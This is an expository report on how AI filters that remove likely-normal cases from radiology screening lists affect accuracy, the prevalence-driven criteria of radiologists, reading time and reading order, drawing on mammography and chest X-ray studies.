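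A fall of 6.6 points is still a large loss, and it made the negative results slightly less trustworthy. A weaker AI can still help a strict reader. At a higher cut-off, where the AI's specificity was 70%, the modeled combined curve lay above the radiologists' own curve for false positive rates up to about 15%. This comparison is approximate because the data contained only one average operating point for the radiologists, so the researchers had to assume that the rest of the radiologists' curve had a similar shape to the AI's.

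The EMBED figures also show how a filter can make radiologists look better than they are. The AI passed 85% of cancers to the radiologists, who found 69.7% of all cancers, or 82% of those on the remaining list. A hospital that checked only this list might conclude that its radiologists had improved from 76%, although they had made the same decisions and the AI had removed some of the cancers they found difficult. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the general rule that if two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive among cases that tested positive on the first.

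The second set, CSAW-CC, came from screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden and included 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without. A commercial AI outperformed the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.85. The correlation was 0.67 for cancers and 0.07 for healthy cases. Mastrianni and colleagues used the decisions of only one of the two original readers, to imitate American single reading. They chose a cut-off at which the AI cleared half of the healthy cases, and grouped the women by how much of the breast was dense tissue, which can hide a cancer.

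| Dense tissue | Sensitivity without filter | Sensitivity with filter | Specificity without filter | Specificity with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7.5% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 88.3% | 95.4% |
| 7.5–22% | 71.8% | 71.6% | 89.0% | 94.3% |
| 22–46% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Over 46% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 89.3% | 93.6% |

Sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 points, while specificity rose by four to seven points. This is close to the ideal, in which the filter removes many false alarms without causing any cancers to be missed. The filter did not help women with the densest breasts. The radiologist missed nearly half of their cancers with or without it.

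A strong AI may reach this level of accuracy without the radiologist. At the more cautious cut-offs in CSAW-CC, the filter and radiologist together did better than the radiologist alone but generally worse than the AI alone. The same was true in a Dutch set of 150 mammograms that radiologists had rated from 0 to 100. The researchers could use those ratings to draw a radiologist's whole curve from data. The copula models matched the simulated results well, but the models that assumed independence did not.

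### Weighing a lost cancer against avoided false alarms

Obuchowski and Bullen show that judging a filter only by how often it would have left radiologists' decisions unchanged penalizes good filters. A filter can only change the outcome of cases that the radiologist called positive. Most of those are false alarms, so a filter that correctly removes more of them agrees with the radiologist less often. In their lung example, where 4% of people have cancer, raising the AI's specificity from 30% to 50% would lower agreement on the radiologist's positive cases from 73% to 56%.

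Fan and colleagues use expected utility instead. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. With their American ratio of 162 false recalls to one cancer, the change that a filter makes is:

net benefit in avoided false recalls = false recalls avoided − 162 × cancers lost

They applied this method to an early simulation, *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* (2019), by Adam Yala and colleagues. Yala and colleagues tested their filter on 26,540 American mammograms, using the original radiologists' readings for every case the AI did not clear. Yee reported in *AI shows promise for reducing mammography workload* that the filter cut the reading by 19.3%, while sensitivity went from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%.

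About 0.7% of the mammograms came from women with cancer. Per 100,000 mammograms, the filter would therefore lose 3.5 of 700 cancers and avoid 695 false recalls. The lost cancers count for 3.5 × 162 = 567 false recalls, which leaves a net benefit of 128. On an ROC plot, all results with the same expected utility lie on a straight line with this slope:

slope = (1 − prevalence) ÷ (prevalence × relative utility)

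Here the slope is 0.88, so a gain of one percentage point in specificity makes up for a loss of 0.88 points in sensitivity. The filter gained 0.7 points of specificity, which makes up for a loss of about 0.6 points in sensitivity, more than the 0.5 points it lost.

That margin is very thin. At a slightly higher cut-off, which removed 20% of the mammograms, sensitivity was 89.5% and specificity 94.3%. The same calculation gives a net loss equivalent to about 450 false recalls per 100,000 mammograms. The test set contained only about 186 cancers, so roughly one more missed cancer is enough to turn the benefit into a loss. Fan and colleagues estimated a 72% probability that the original filter improved expected utility and concluded that they could not show an improvement. The loss was clear at a cut-off that removed half of the mammograms, where the filter would lose 55 cancers per 100,000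 mammograms and the false recalls it avoided would make up for only about 15 of them.

### If the radiologists change

All of these simulations assume that radiologists keep the same criterion when a filter removes part of their list, which the researchers themselves doubt. Mastrianni and colleagues call it "an unlikely assumption" because radiologists shift their criterion as prevalence changes, and Fan and colleagues expect a larger shift when the filter removes more cases.

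Pedemonte and colleagues made the same assumption but were less concerned about prevalence. Removing half the negative examinations would raise the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.5% to 1%, and they suspected that radiologists might not notice. They thought it more likely that knowing the AI had removed the easy cases would help radiologists concentrate and find more cancers, but they had not tested this.

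Obuchowski and Bullen add that the normal cases left on the list will be harder than average, and that readers may react to knowing that the AI could not clear them. Old readings can't show any of these effects, because the radiologists were reading the full list. Obuchowski and Bullen therefore propose that readers interpret scans both with and without the filter. Half of the scans in their design show cancer, so it would not reproduce the effect of cancer prevalence rising from 0.5% to 1%. Only prospective studies in real screening could measure that effect.

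If radiologists become more lenient but no less skilled, they will find more cancers and recall more healthy women than a simulation predicts. This moves them along the combined ROC curve without changing it, which is why Obuchowski and Bullen prefer to judge filters by the AUC. Fan and colleagues argue that a simulation gives a lower bound on expected utility, since radiologists would adjust their criterion to do better. That is reasonable if they adjust in the right direction and by the right amount. With the EMBED filter, a more lenient criterion could raise the combined sensitivity above 69.7%, but not above 85%, because the AI has already cleared the other 15% of cancers.

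## How the share of abnormal cases changes the reader

A filter that removes normal cases makes abnormal ones more common on the list the radiologist reads. Psychologists have mostly studied the opposite change, and they have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. They call this the low-prevalence effect. If it also works in reverse, radiologists reading a filtered list should find a larger share of the cancers on it and also recall a larger share of the healthy women.

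### Rare targets in the laboratory and the clinic

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues gave volunteers unlimited time to search for targets in cluttered pictures, somewhat like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022).

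Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in working radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, under false names into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital. Each mammogram went to a single radiologist, and nobody reported noticing a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours.

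| | Routine work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false recalls was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in routine work. In the test session, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible.

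The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and her colleagues argue that a lack of motivation can't explain the extra misses in routine work, because radiologists would be more motivated when they believed they were reading for real patients. But a radiologist may recall more freely in a test, where no healthy woman will have to come back for a needless biopsy. The researchers considered a cleaner experiment impossible because if 10% of the mammograms in ordinary screening showed cancer, the radiologists would know at once that something was wrong.

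### Why people miss rare targets

The best-supported explanation is that people become stricter, demanding more evidence before they call something a target. Psychologists separate strictness from skill by supposing that every mammogram gives the reader some amount of evidence for cancer. These amounts form a bell curve among healthy women and another of the same width, centered higher, among women with cancer. The distance between the two centers, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures skill. Strictness is measured by the criterion, the amount of evidence the reader requires before calling a mammogram abnormal. A reader with a d′ of 0 is guessing. A reader with a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the centers has a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%. Moving the criterion changes both percentages without changing d′.

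*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence (1% to 30%) with one between 40% and 60%. At low prevalence, people set a much stricter threshold for reporting a target, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. The average shift in threshold may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can indicate that studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers also could not get usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

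People may also give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Kunar describes eye-tracking experiments in which people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look directly at the target. If a filter raises prevalence and radiologists search each image longer as a result, they will find more abnormalities but lose some of the time the filter saved.

A third possibility is that people see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of everyday objects, and half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

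| Share of displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When volunteers could correct their answers, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain missed cancers, since a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image and their volunteers spent less than three. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that later experiments found the low-prevalence effect survives in harder searches even when people can correct their answers. Slips therefore seem to explain much of the effect in fast, easy searches but little of it in radiology.

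Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's attention while they searched for targets at 10% and 50% prevalence. They attribute most misses at low prevalence to wandering attention. Their participants came from the general population, so it is unclear how far this applies to radiologists.

Feedback affects the size of the shift, and perhaps its direction. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Without such feedback, people sorting ambiguous items sometimes widen a category instead as its members become rarer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices had to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Caruso and colleagues report that both groups became stricter at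 low prevalence when they received feedback, and that neither shifted significantly without it.

A radiologist learns whether a recalled woman has cancer only after further tests, and may learn of a missed cancer years later or never. Laboratory experiments with instant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect in hospitals. But the radiologists in the experiment by Evans and colleagues received only the usual clinical feedback, and they still missed far more cancers in routine practice than in the test session.

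### Radiologists whose accuracy did not change

In a laboratory experiment published in 2003, David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence, the share of abnormal cases, had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. Their grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan to vary prevalence from about 33% down to about 2%. The finding seemed to show that prevalence doesn't affect radiologists, and Fleck and Mitroff cited it as a reason to look for other causes of missed cancers.

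Gur and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, which doesn't change when a reader only becomes stricter or more lenient. A radiologist could miss twice as many cancers at low prevalence and still have the same AUC if false alarms fell to match. Their 2008 reanalysis of the data found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a change in strictness. On that interpretation, the experiment agrees with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which found a change in strictness but not in skill.

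In another study from the same group, *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had previously read in the clinic, this time in a set with a larger share of abnormal cases. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, which is harder to reconcile with Evans and colleagues' finding that more cancers were missed in the clinic. Both results can be true, because radiologists who recall patients freely in a test may find more cancers and still perform worse overall if they also raise many more false alarms. But the 2008 result is a reason not to attribute every difference between a test and real work to prevalence.

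Telling readers different things about the same images avoids that problem. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 radiologists in three groups the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. Each group expected a different number of abnormal X-rays, but this did not affect their accuracy, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists looked for cancer on 47 chest X-rays, with clinical histories that made it seem more or less likely. Those who expected more cancer called too many X-rays abnormal.

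Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even found the opposite of the expected effect. Their participants looked for three kinds of lesion at once, with prevalences from 2% to 40%, and the radiologists missed a larger share of the most common kind than of the others. The evidence is thus more mixed for radiologists than for volunteers. It better supports a change in how readily radiologists call an image abnormal than a change in how well they tell abnormal from normal.

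### The Karolinska reader study

One reader study comes closer to the situation of a radiologist who reads cases after an AI has filtered them. The researchers took the mammograms of 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half had a diagnosis of breast cancer within two years, and the other half were healthy. In the original screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either flagged it, two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman. Three other radiologists repeated the whole procedure, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with an AI's score for each examination and its marks on suspicious areas. Nobody told them how many of the women had cancer.

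| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% (232 of 379) | 98% (373 of 379) |
| Enriched list, no AI | 81% (307 of 379) | 67% (255 of 379) |
| Enriched list, with AI | 75% (284 of 379) | 86% (326 of 379) |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original radiologists had, but they recalled 124 healthy women instead of six. The researchers think that the study radiologists gradually realized how common cancer was among the cases and unintentionally lowered their threshold for recall.

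That may be part of the explanation, but the comparison has serious confounds. The radiologists were different people, and their unnecessary recalls would not harm any patient. They also lacked the earlier mammograms, biopsy history and symptom records that the original radiologists could use. An earlier mammogram can show that a suspicious patch has been unchanged for years. Without it, a radiologist has more reason to recall the woman, whatever the prevalence.

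A change of criterion alone does not seem to explain the results. If the bell curves described above apply, the original readings correspond to a d′ of about 2.4. A reader with that d′ who became lenient enough to have a specificity of 67% would find about 98% of the cancers. The study radiologists found 81%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3. The calculation is rough, partly because some of the cancers may not have been visible at all, but it suggests that the study radiologists were also worse at telling cancer from normal tissue. Missing information is a likely reason, so we can't tell from the study how much of the change came from prevalence.

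With the AI's advice, the radiologists' results moved partway back toward their colleagues' original results. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. One radiologist changed 66 assessments from positive to negative and 2 from negative to positive, and the other changed 102 and 4. Nearly all the changes to negative involved images that the radiologists had rated 3 on a suspicion scale from 1 to 5. The AI's advice was more likely to lead them to dismiss a real cancer if its signs were subtle, such as a distortion in the tissue.

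The value of this advice depends on the share of women on the list who have cancer. Here it avoided about three false recalls for each additional cancer missed. If sensitivity and specificity changed by the same amounts on a list where 0.6% of women have cancer, it would avoid about 500 false recalls per additional cancer missed, far more than the 111 or 162 that Fan and colleagues' ratios require. The cut-off for AI flags should therefore suit the list on which radiologists will see them.

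Average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. Timing stopped when the radiologist decided whether to flag the examination, so it excluded the time spent describing any findings. The radiologists always used the AI in the second session, on mammograms they had already read once, so the AI may not account for the whole reduction.

### How far an ideal reader would move

Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for a given prevalence. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given appearance is among women with cancer than among healthy women. The reader should recall a woman if her mammogram's likelihood ratio exceeds:

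required likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

Here p is prevalence, so the first bracket is the number of healthy women for each woman with cancer. That number is 166 at a prevalence of 0.6%. The breast filter from the earlier table of 10,000 cases raises prevalence to 1.6% and lowers the number to 60, so the required likelihood ratio falls by a factor of about 2.8.

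With two bell curves of equal width, the criterion should move by the natural logarithm of this factor, divided by d′. For a reader with a d′ of 2, that is 1.02 ÷ 2, or about half a standard deviation. The chest filter from the same table raises prevalence from 70% to 81%, which lowers the required ratio 1.8-fold and moves the ideal criterion by about 0.3 standard deviations.

The effect on patients could be large. The next table uses the breast filter, a reader with a d′ of 2, and the American estimate that a miss is as bad as 162 false recalls. It assumes that the AI and the reader make independent errors.

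| Per 10,000 women | Required likelihood ratio | Cancers found, out of 60 | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.02 | 50 | 1,551 |
| Filter, reader keeps the old criterion | 1.02 | 49 | 543 |
| Filter, reader adopts the ideal criterion | 0.37 | 54 | 1,071 |

The false recalls far exceed what a European program would accept, but the pattern matters more than the number. A reader who doesn't adjust finds slightly fewer cancers than with no filter and recalls about a third as many healthy women. A reader who adjusts fully finds more cancers than with no filter and still recalls fewer healthy women. Fan and colleagues had this improvement in mind when they called simulations with unchanged readings a lower bound.

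There are two reasons to doubt that a real radiologist would or should move this far. The first is that the healthy cases left on the list are harder. Suppose the AI and the radiologist respond to the same features. The filter then removes only the images that would have looked least suspicious to the radiologist. Among the images that look moderately suspicious, the share with cancer is unchanged, so the criterion should stay where it was. The full shift of half a standard deviation is right only if the AI's decision is unrelated to how an image will look to the radiologist. Real filters fall in between. In the data Mastrianni and colleagues used, the AI's scores and the radiologists' assessments were nearly unrelated among healthy women, which suggests that the remaining healthy cases would be only slightly harder than average.

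The other reason is that people adjust much less than an ideal reader would. Between the two phases of the experiment by Evans and colleagues, prevalence rose from about 1% to 50%. An ideal reader with a d′ of 2 would move their criterion by 2.3 standard deviations in response. The rates of missed cancers and false recalls suggest that the radiologists moved theirs by about 0.4. If readers move their criterion in proportion to the ideal shift, a filter that raises prevalence from 0.6% to 1.6% would move it by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the example above, that would raise the reader's sensitivity from 84% to about 86% and the false positive rate from 16% to about 18%. This estimate is very rough because it relies on 15 missed cancers and assumes that only prevalence changed between the clinic and the test.

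No experiment described here has measured such a small change, and the available data lead to different predictions. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grows roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence in percentage points, so an increase of one point would have almost no effect. However, all their comparisons involved differences of at least 25 points and prevalences of at least 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that the share of targets found rises with the logarithm of their frequency. On a logarithmic scale, going from 0.6% to 1.6% is as large a step as going from about 19% to 50%. Evans and colleagues assumed that their inserted mammograms did not affect the radiologists, although they raised prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. If the logarithmic rule holds in the clinic, that assumption was wrong, and the radiologists might have missed even more than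 30% of the cancers at the usual prevalence.

It is also unclear whether radiologists respond to the prevalence of cancer or of suspicious findings. With the filter, a radiologist would see a cancer about once in 61 mammograms instead of once in 167, but would not know which suspicious cases were cancers until later. *How one block of trials influences the next* gives a prevalence of about 0.5% for cancer in breast screening and 5% to 10% for findings that need more testing. A radiologist may therefore notice an increase in suspicious-looking mammograms long before noticing an increase in cancers. The radiologist could then adopt a more lenient criterion, or a stricter one if worried about recalling too many women.

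### Lists labeled low-risk

A hospital may still have radiologists read the cases that score below the cut-off, perhaps at the end of the queue or with one reader instead of two. This protects patients only if the radiologists read those cases carefully, and a list with few abnormal cases does little to encourage careful reading.

In the breast example, the 6,463 mammograms below the cut-off include about 1.8 cancers, or one in 3,600. The required likelihood ratio for this list is about 22 times as high as for the full list, so the ideal criterion moves up by about 1.5 standard deviations, three times as far as it moves down for the remaining list. If the reader with a d′ of 2 adjusted fully, they would catch only 29% of the cancers that the AI had missed, down from 84%. This adjustment would still be sensible, given the harms of false recalls.

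Radiologists seem to look less closely when they expect to find little. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability in searching* uses viewing times from two experiments by Reed and colleagues, in which 15 of 30 chest X-rays were abnormal. Radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal X-ray when they had been led to expect nine abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they had been led to expect 22. Accuracy did not change in one of these experiments, so the extra time may not have been useful. But the radiologists might have missed more if the abnormalities had been subtler or if there had been thousands of normal images instead of 15.

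People miss very rare targets most often. *The ultra-rare-item effect* uses data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, says that any particular sign of cancer can be about ten times rarer than cancer itself. So even on an ordinary screening list, some signs are as rare as the items players usually missed, and on a low-risk list all of them are likely to be that rare.

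Hospitals can reduce this risk by mixing low-scoring cases into the ordinary list and hiding their scores. The radiologist then has no reason to rush through any particular case. But hospitals then can't move those cases to the end of the queue, and they don't reduce the amount of reading unless some cases get fewer readers.

### Adding targets to the list

A hospital could also make abnormal cases more common without removing normal ones, by inserting cases it already knows to be abnormal. Wolfe's group tried many other ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased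 false alarms. The group had not had a chance to try them in radiology when *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* appeared.

Chen and Howe tested whether inserted targets could replace double reading, which in their version had a third person settle disagreements. In the alternative, only one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images, which always contained a target, and received feedback on them. These extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The participants, mostly students with no training in radiology, knew about the inserted targets, as radiologists would have to know.

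In the first experiment, participants looked for the letter T on a speckled background. They probably found more of the real targets with the new method, but there was some evidence that they also made more false alarms. In the second, the targets were blurred disks that looked more like tumors. Participants again probably found more targets, but the false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that this was too many false alarms for a screening program and advised against a clinical trial.

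Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had better results with a simpler search. Students looked for a T among 11 Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers scattered another 50 displays with a T among these and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the inserted targets were the same kind as the real one. Eye tracking suggested that the inserted targets drew the students' attention to similar shapes rather than making them more willing to report a target. A breast screening program would therefore need to insert cases with many kinds of cancer, or it might train radiologists to look for some at the expense of others.

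Adding a small number of mammograms with cancer would match the change in prevalence that a filter makes. In the breast example, adding about 106 to the original 10,000 would raise prevalence from 0.6% to 1.6%, the same as removing 6,463 cases. This would also let researchers measure how radiologists respond to that change in ordinary work, without leaving any patient's mammogram unread. Evans and colleagues have shown that inserting cases is possible but laborious, since each one needs a fictitious identity, a plausible history and a block to keep it out of the official records.

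## Reading speed and accuracy in sorted or thinned lists

A filter that removes 65% of the cases on a list saves less than 65% of the reading time, because it mostly removes the quick ones. The saving is:

share of time saved = share of cases removed × (average time on a removed case ÷ average time on all cases)

Suppose a radiologist spends an average of 60 seconds on each of 100 mammograms, or 100 minutes in all. The 65 that the filter would remove take only 36 seconds each, so removing them saves 39 of the 100 minutes. The other 35 take 61 minutes, or about 105 seconds each. A department that expected to save 65% of the reading time would have planned for 35 minutes and would need 61.

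Even the 39% saving depends on the radiologist reading the remaining cases as quickly as before. If each case took 10% longer, perhaps because the radiologist expected to find more cancers, the saving would fall to 33%. If each took 64% longer, there would be no saving.

### Measured reading times

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, timed radiologists in everyday German screening. Vara's AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. The radiologists still read these, spending an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on each of the others. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists at a South Korean hospital on 18,680 chest X-rays. The radiologists could see the AI's results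 for two months and worked without them for another two. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

| | Cases the AI scored as normal | Average time on these | Average time on the rest | Share of reading time spent on the normal-scored cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 65% | 36 s | 105 s | 39% |
| German mammograms, AI tag visible | 57% | 39 s | 67 s | 43% |
| Korean chest X-rays, AI hidden | 55% | 13.1 s | 18.4 s | 47% |
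| Korean chest X-rays, AI visible | 63% | 10.8 s | 18.6 s | 49% |

Eisemann and colleagues calculate that leaving the tagged examinations unread would reduce the number of examinations to read by 56.7%. Reading time would fall by about 43%.

In these studies, cases that the AI scored as normal took 76% to 85% of the average reading time, so the 60% in the worked example is pessimistic. At the measured ratios, removing 65% of cases would save 50% to 55% of the time. But the measured ratios may be too high. The German averages include some very long readings, possibly caused by interruptions, and the median for tagged examinations was only 16 seconds. Shin and colleagues excluded the longest 12% of readings, which may have been mostly of abnormal X-rays. Some timings, like those in the Karolinska reader study, also exclude the time spent describing findings, and a filter saves little of that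 time.

Showing radiologists the AI's result already saves some of the time that a filter would save. In the Korean hospital, it cut the time spent on low-scoring X-rays from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds but didn't significantly change the time spent on high-scoring ones. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* reports a similar pattern for breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. AI support reduced reading time by 11% overall and by 30% for the examinations with the lowest scores. A hospital that already shows its radiologists AI scores would therefore gain less from a filter than one that doesn't.

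Reading time seems to depend less on whether a woman has cancer than on how suspicious the AI rates her mammogram. In a reader study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, consultants without AI spent 73 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 88 on those with it. In a Chinese study, *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, the medians were 202 and 221 seconds. Cancers are also rare in screening, so they take up very little of the total reading time. Most of the slow cases must be suspicious-looking mammograms from healthy women. A filter can remove more of these only with a higher cut-off, which also misses more cancers.

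### Reading in order of breast density

A hospital may be able to save time by reordering the list, without removing any cases. In *Enhancing Radiologist Reading Performance by Ordering Screening Mammograms* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2024), 13 Dutch screening radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Each radiologist read all 150 in three orders, at least two weeks apart. One order was random, and another ran from the least dense breasts to the densest, as measured by software.

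For the third, the researchers used self-supervised learning, in which a neural network learns to describe unlabeled images. They trained the network to give similar descriptions to images of the same woman and different ones to images of different women. They then arranged the examinations so that each was followed by the one that looked most like it.

| Order | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median time per examination |
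|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 81% | 86% | 27.9 s |
| Rising density | 0.93 | 81% | 89% | 24.3 s |
| Similar-looking images together | 0.92 | 80% | 84% | 28.4 s |

Radiologists read mammograms 13% faster when the images were sorted by density, and they still read every one. The time saving was a third of that in the worked example. The AUC rose slightly but significantly, with increases for 12 of the 13 radiologists. Specificity also rose, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for two comparisons (P = 0.04, against a threshold of 0.025).

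The proposed explanation is visual adaptation. *Adaptation Aftereffects in the Perception of Radiological Images* describes how the visual system constantly adjusts its sensitivity to what a person is looking at. After a reader views images of several similar breasts, the ordinary texture should become less noticeable and anything unusual should stand out more. In earlier experiments that Gommers and colleagues cite, non-radiologists found simulated targets in fatty or dense tissue faster after adapting to that type of tissue.

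Some results fit this explanation. Radiologists rated the same breasts as denser when reading them in order of density, as they would if they had adapted to the preceding, fattier breasts. Eye tracking showed that they looked at fewer points per examination (47 instead of 52) and spent less time on the area around a cancer (3.7 seconds instead of 4.6). However, they did not look at the cancer any sooner, which they probably would have done if adaptation had made cancers stand out. Gommers and colleagues suggest that adaptation may instead have helped radiologists judge what they had found.

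The density order also put the easy mammograms first and the difficult ones last, which might have helped for reasons unrelated to adaptation. Reading from dense to fatty would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did not have room for a fourth order. The radiologists also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and they knew the list contained an unusual number of cancers.

Grouping similar-looking images did not improve accuracy and made reading slightly slower, although it should also have promoted adaptation. One reason may be that it also grouped cancers together. The list opened with 22 cancers in a row (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*), which may have made the radiologists doubt their decisions. Such long runs would be very unlikely in real screening, so this order might do better there.

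Gommers also proposes sorting by AI score, from high to low, so that radiologists read most of the cancers early in a session. She knew of no study that had tested this. This order might improve sensitivity at the start of the list, but radiologists may read the low-risk cases at the end less carefully.

### Fatigue over a batch

The CO-OPS trial in English breast screening also changed the reading order, but it did not sort mammograms by density, difficulty or anything else. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) wanted to know whether readers miss more cancers toward the end of a batch. Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement and have often seen it in laboratory tasks that require watching for rare signals over long periods. In double reading, if both readers take a batch in the same order, both are tired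 when they reach the last mammograms. If one starts from the end, every woman should have at least one fairly fresh reader.

The researchers randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Disagreements between the two readers | 3.43% | 3.48% |

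None of the differences was statistically significant. This is compatible with the density study, because reversing a batch does not group similar breasts together. It also suggests that fatigue causes few missed cancers in short batches. The median batch had 35 women, and a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, so readers' vigilance may not have had time to decline.

But many readers went through several batches without stopping. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used the trial's data to follow them for up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Sensitivity did not change, even when the researchers counted cancers diagnosed in the three years after screening. The recall rate fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% at the 200th case, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The same pattern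 appeared whichever end of the batch the reader started from, so easier cases at the end did not cause it.

The readers seem to have become stricter about whom to recall without becoming less skilled. In England, this did not measurably reduce the number of cancers they found, perhaps because readers there recall many women with only slight signs, and stricter readers stop recalling those women first. But readers could take breaks when they wanted, and tired readers may have stopped, so the results don't show what would happen if they had to continue.

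In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, radiologists' decisions became slightly worse over the first 100 cases, judged by Fan and colleagues' ratios. According to the summary by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000 women and cancers detected fell by 0.2 per 1,000. That is 50 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed, fewer than the 111 or 162 that the ratios require. However, these were individual decisions in a program with double reading. The study was observational, and radiologists may have moved difficult cases to later in the session.

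If radiologists are slower and recall more women at the start of a session, shortening the list would raise their average reading time per case and their recall rate. Based on the English timings, a radiologist who stopped after 35 cases would spend roughly 5% longer per case on average than one who read 100. A department can avoid this by combining several filtered lists into one session.

### Lists without the easy cases

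A filtered list still contains many normal cases. In the earlier breast example, more than 98% of the remaining mammograms were normal. Filtering mostly removes the easy normal cases, which give radiologists a rest and remind them what an unremarkable image looks like.

With the timings from the worked example, a radiologist would read about 34 mammograms an hour instead of 60, but more of them would need a careful look. It isn't clear whether this would be more tiring. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues note that psychologists have blamed lapses in vigilance on both too little mental effort and too much, so a filtered list could reduce boredom while increasing strain. They also describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose vigilance declined under a high workload but showed little sign of declining under a low or medium one. In that study, a higher workload meant that bags arrived faster,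 whereas a filter makes the average case harder.

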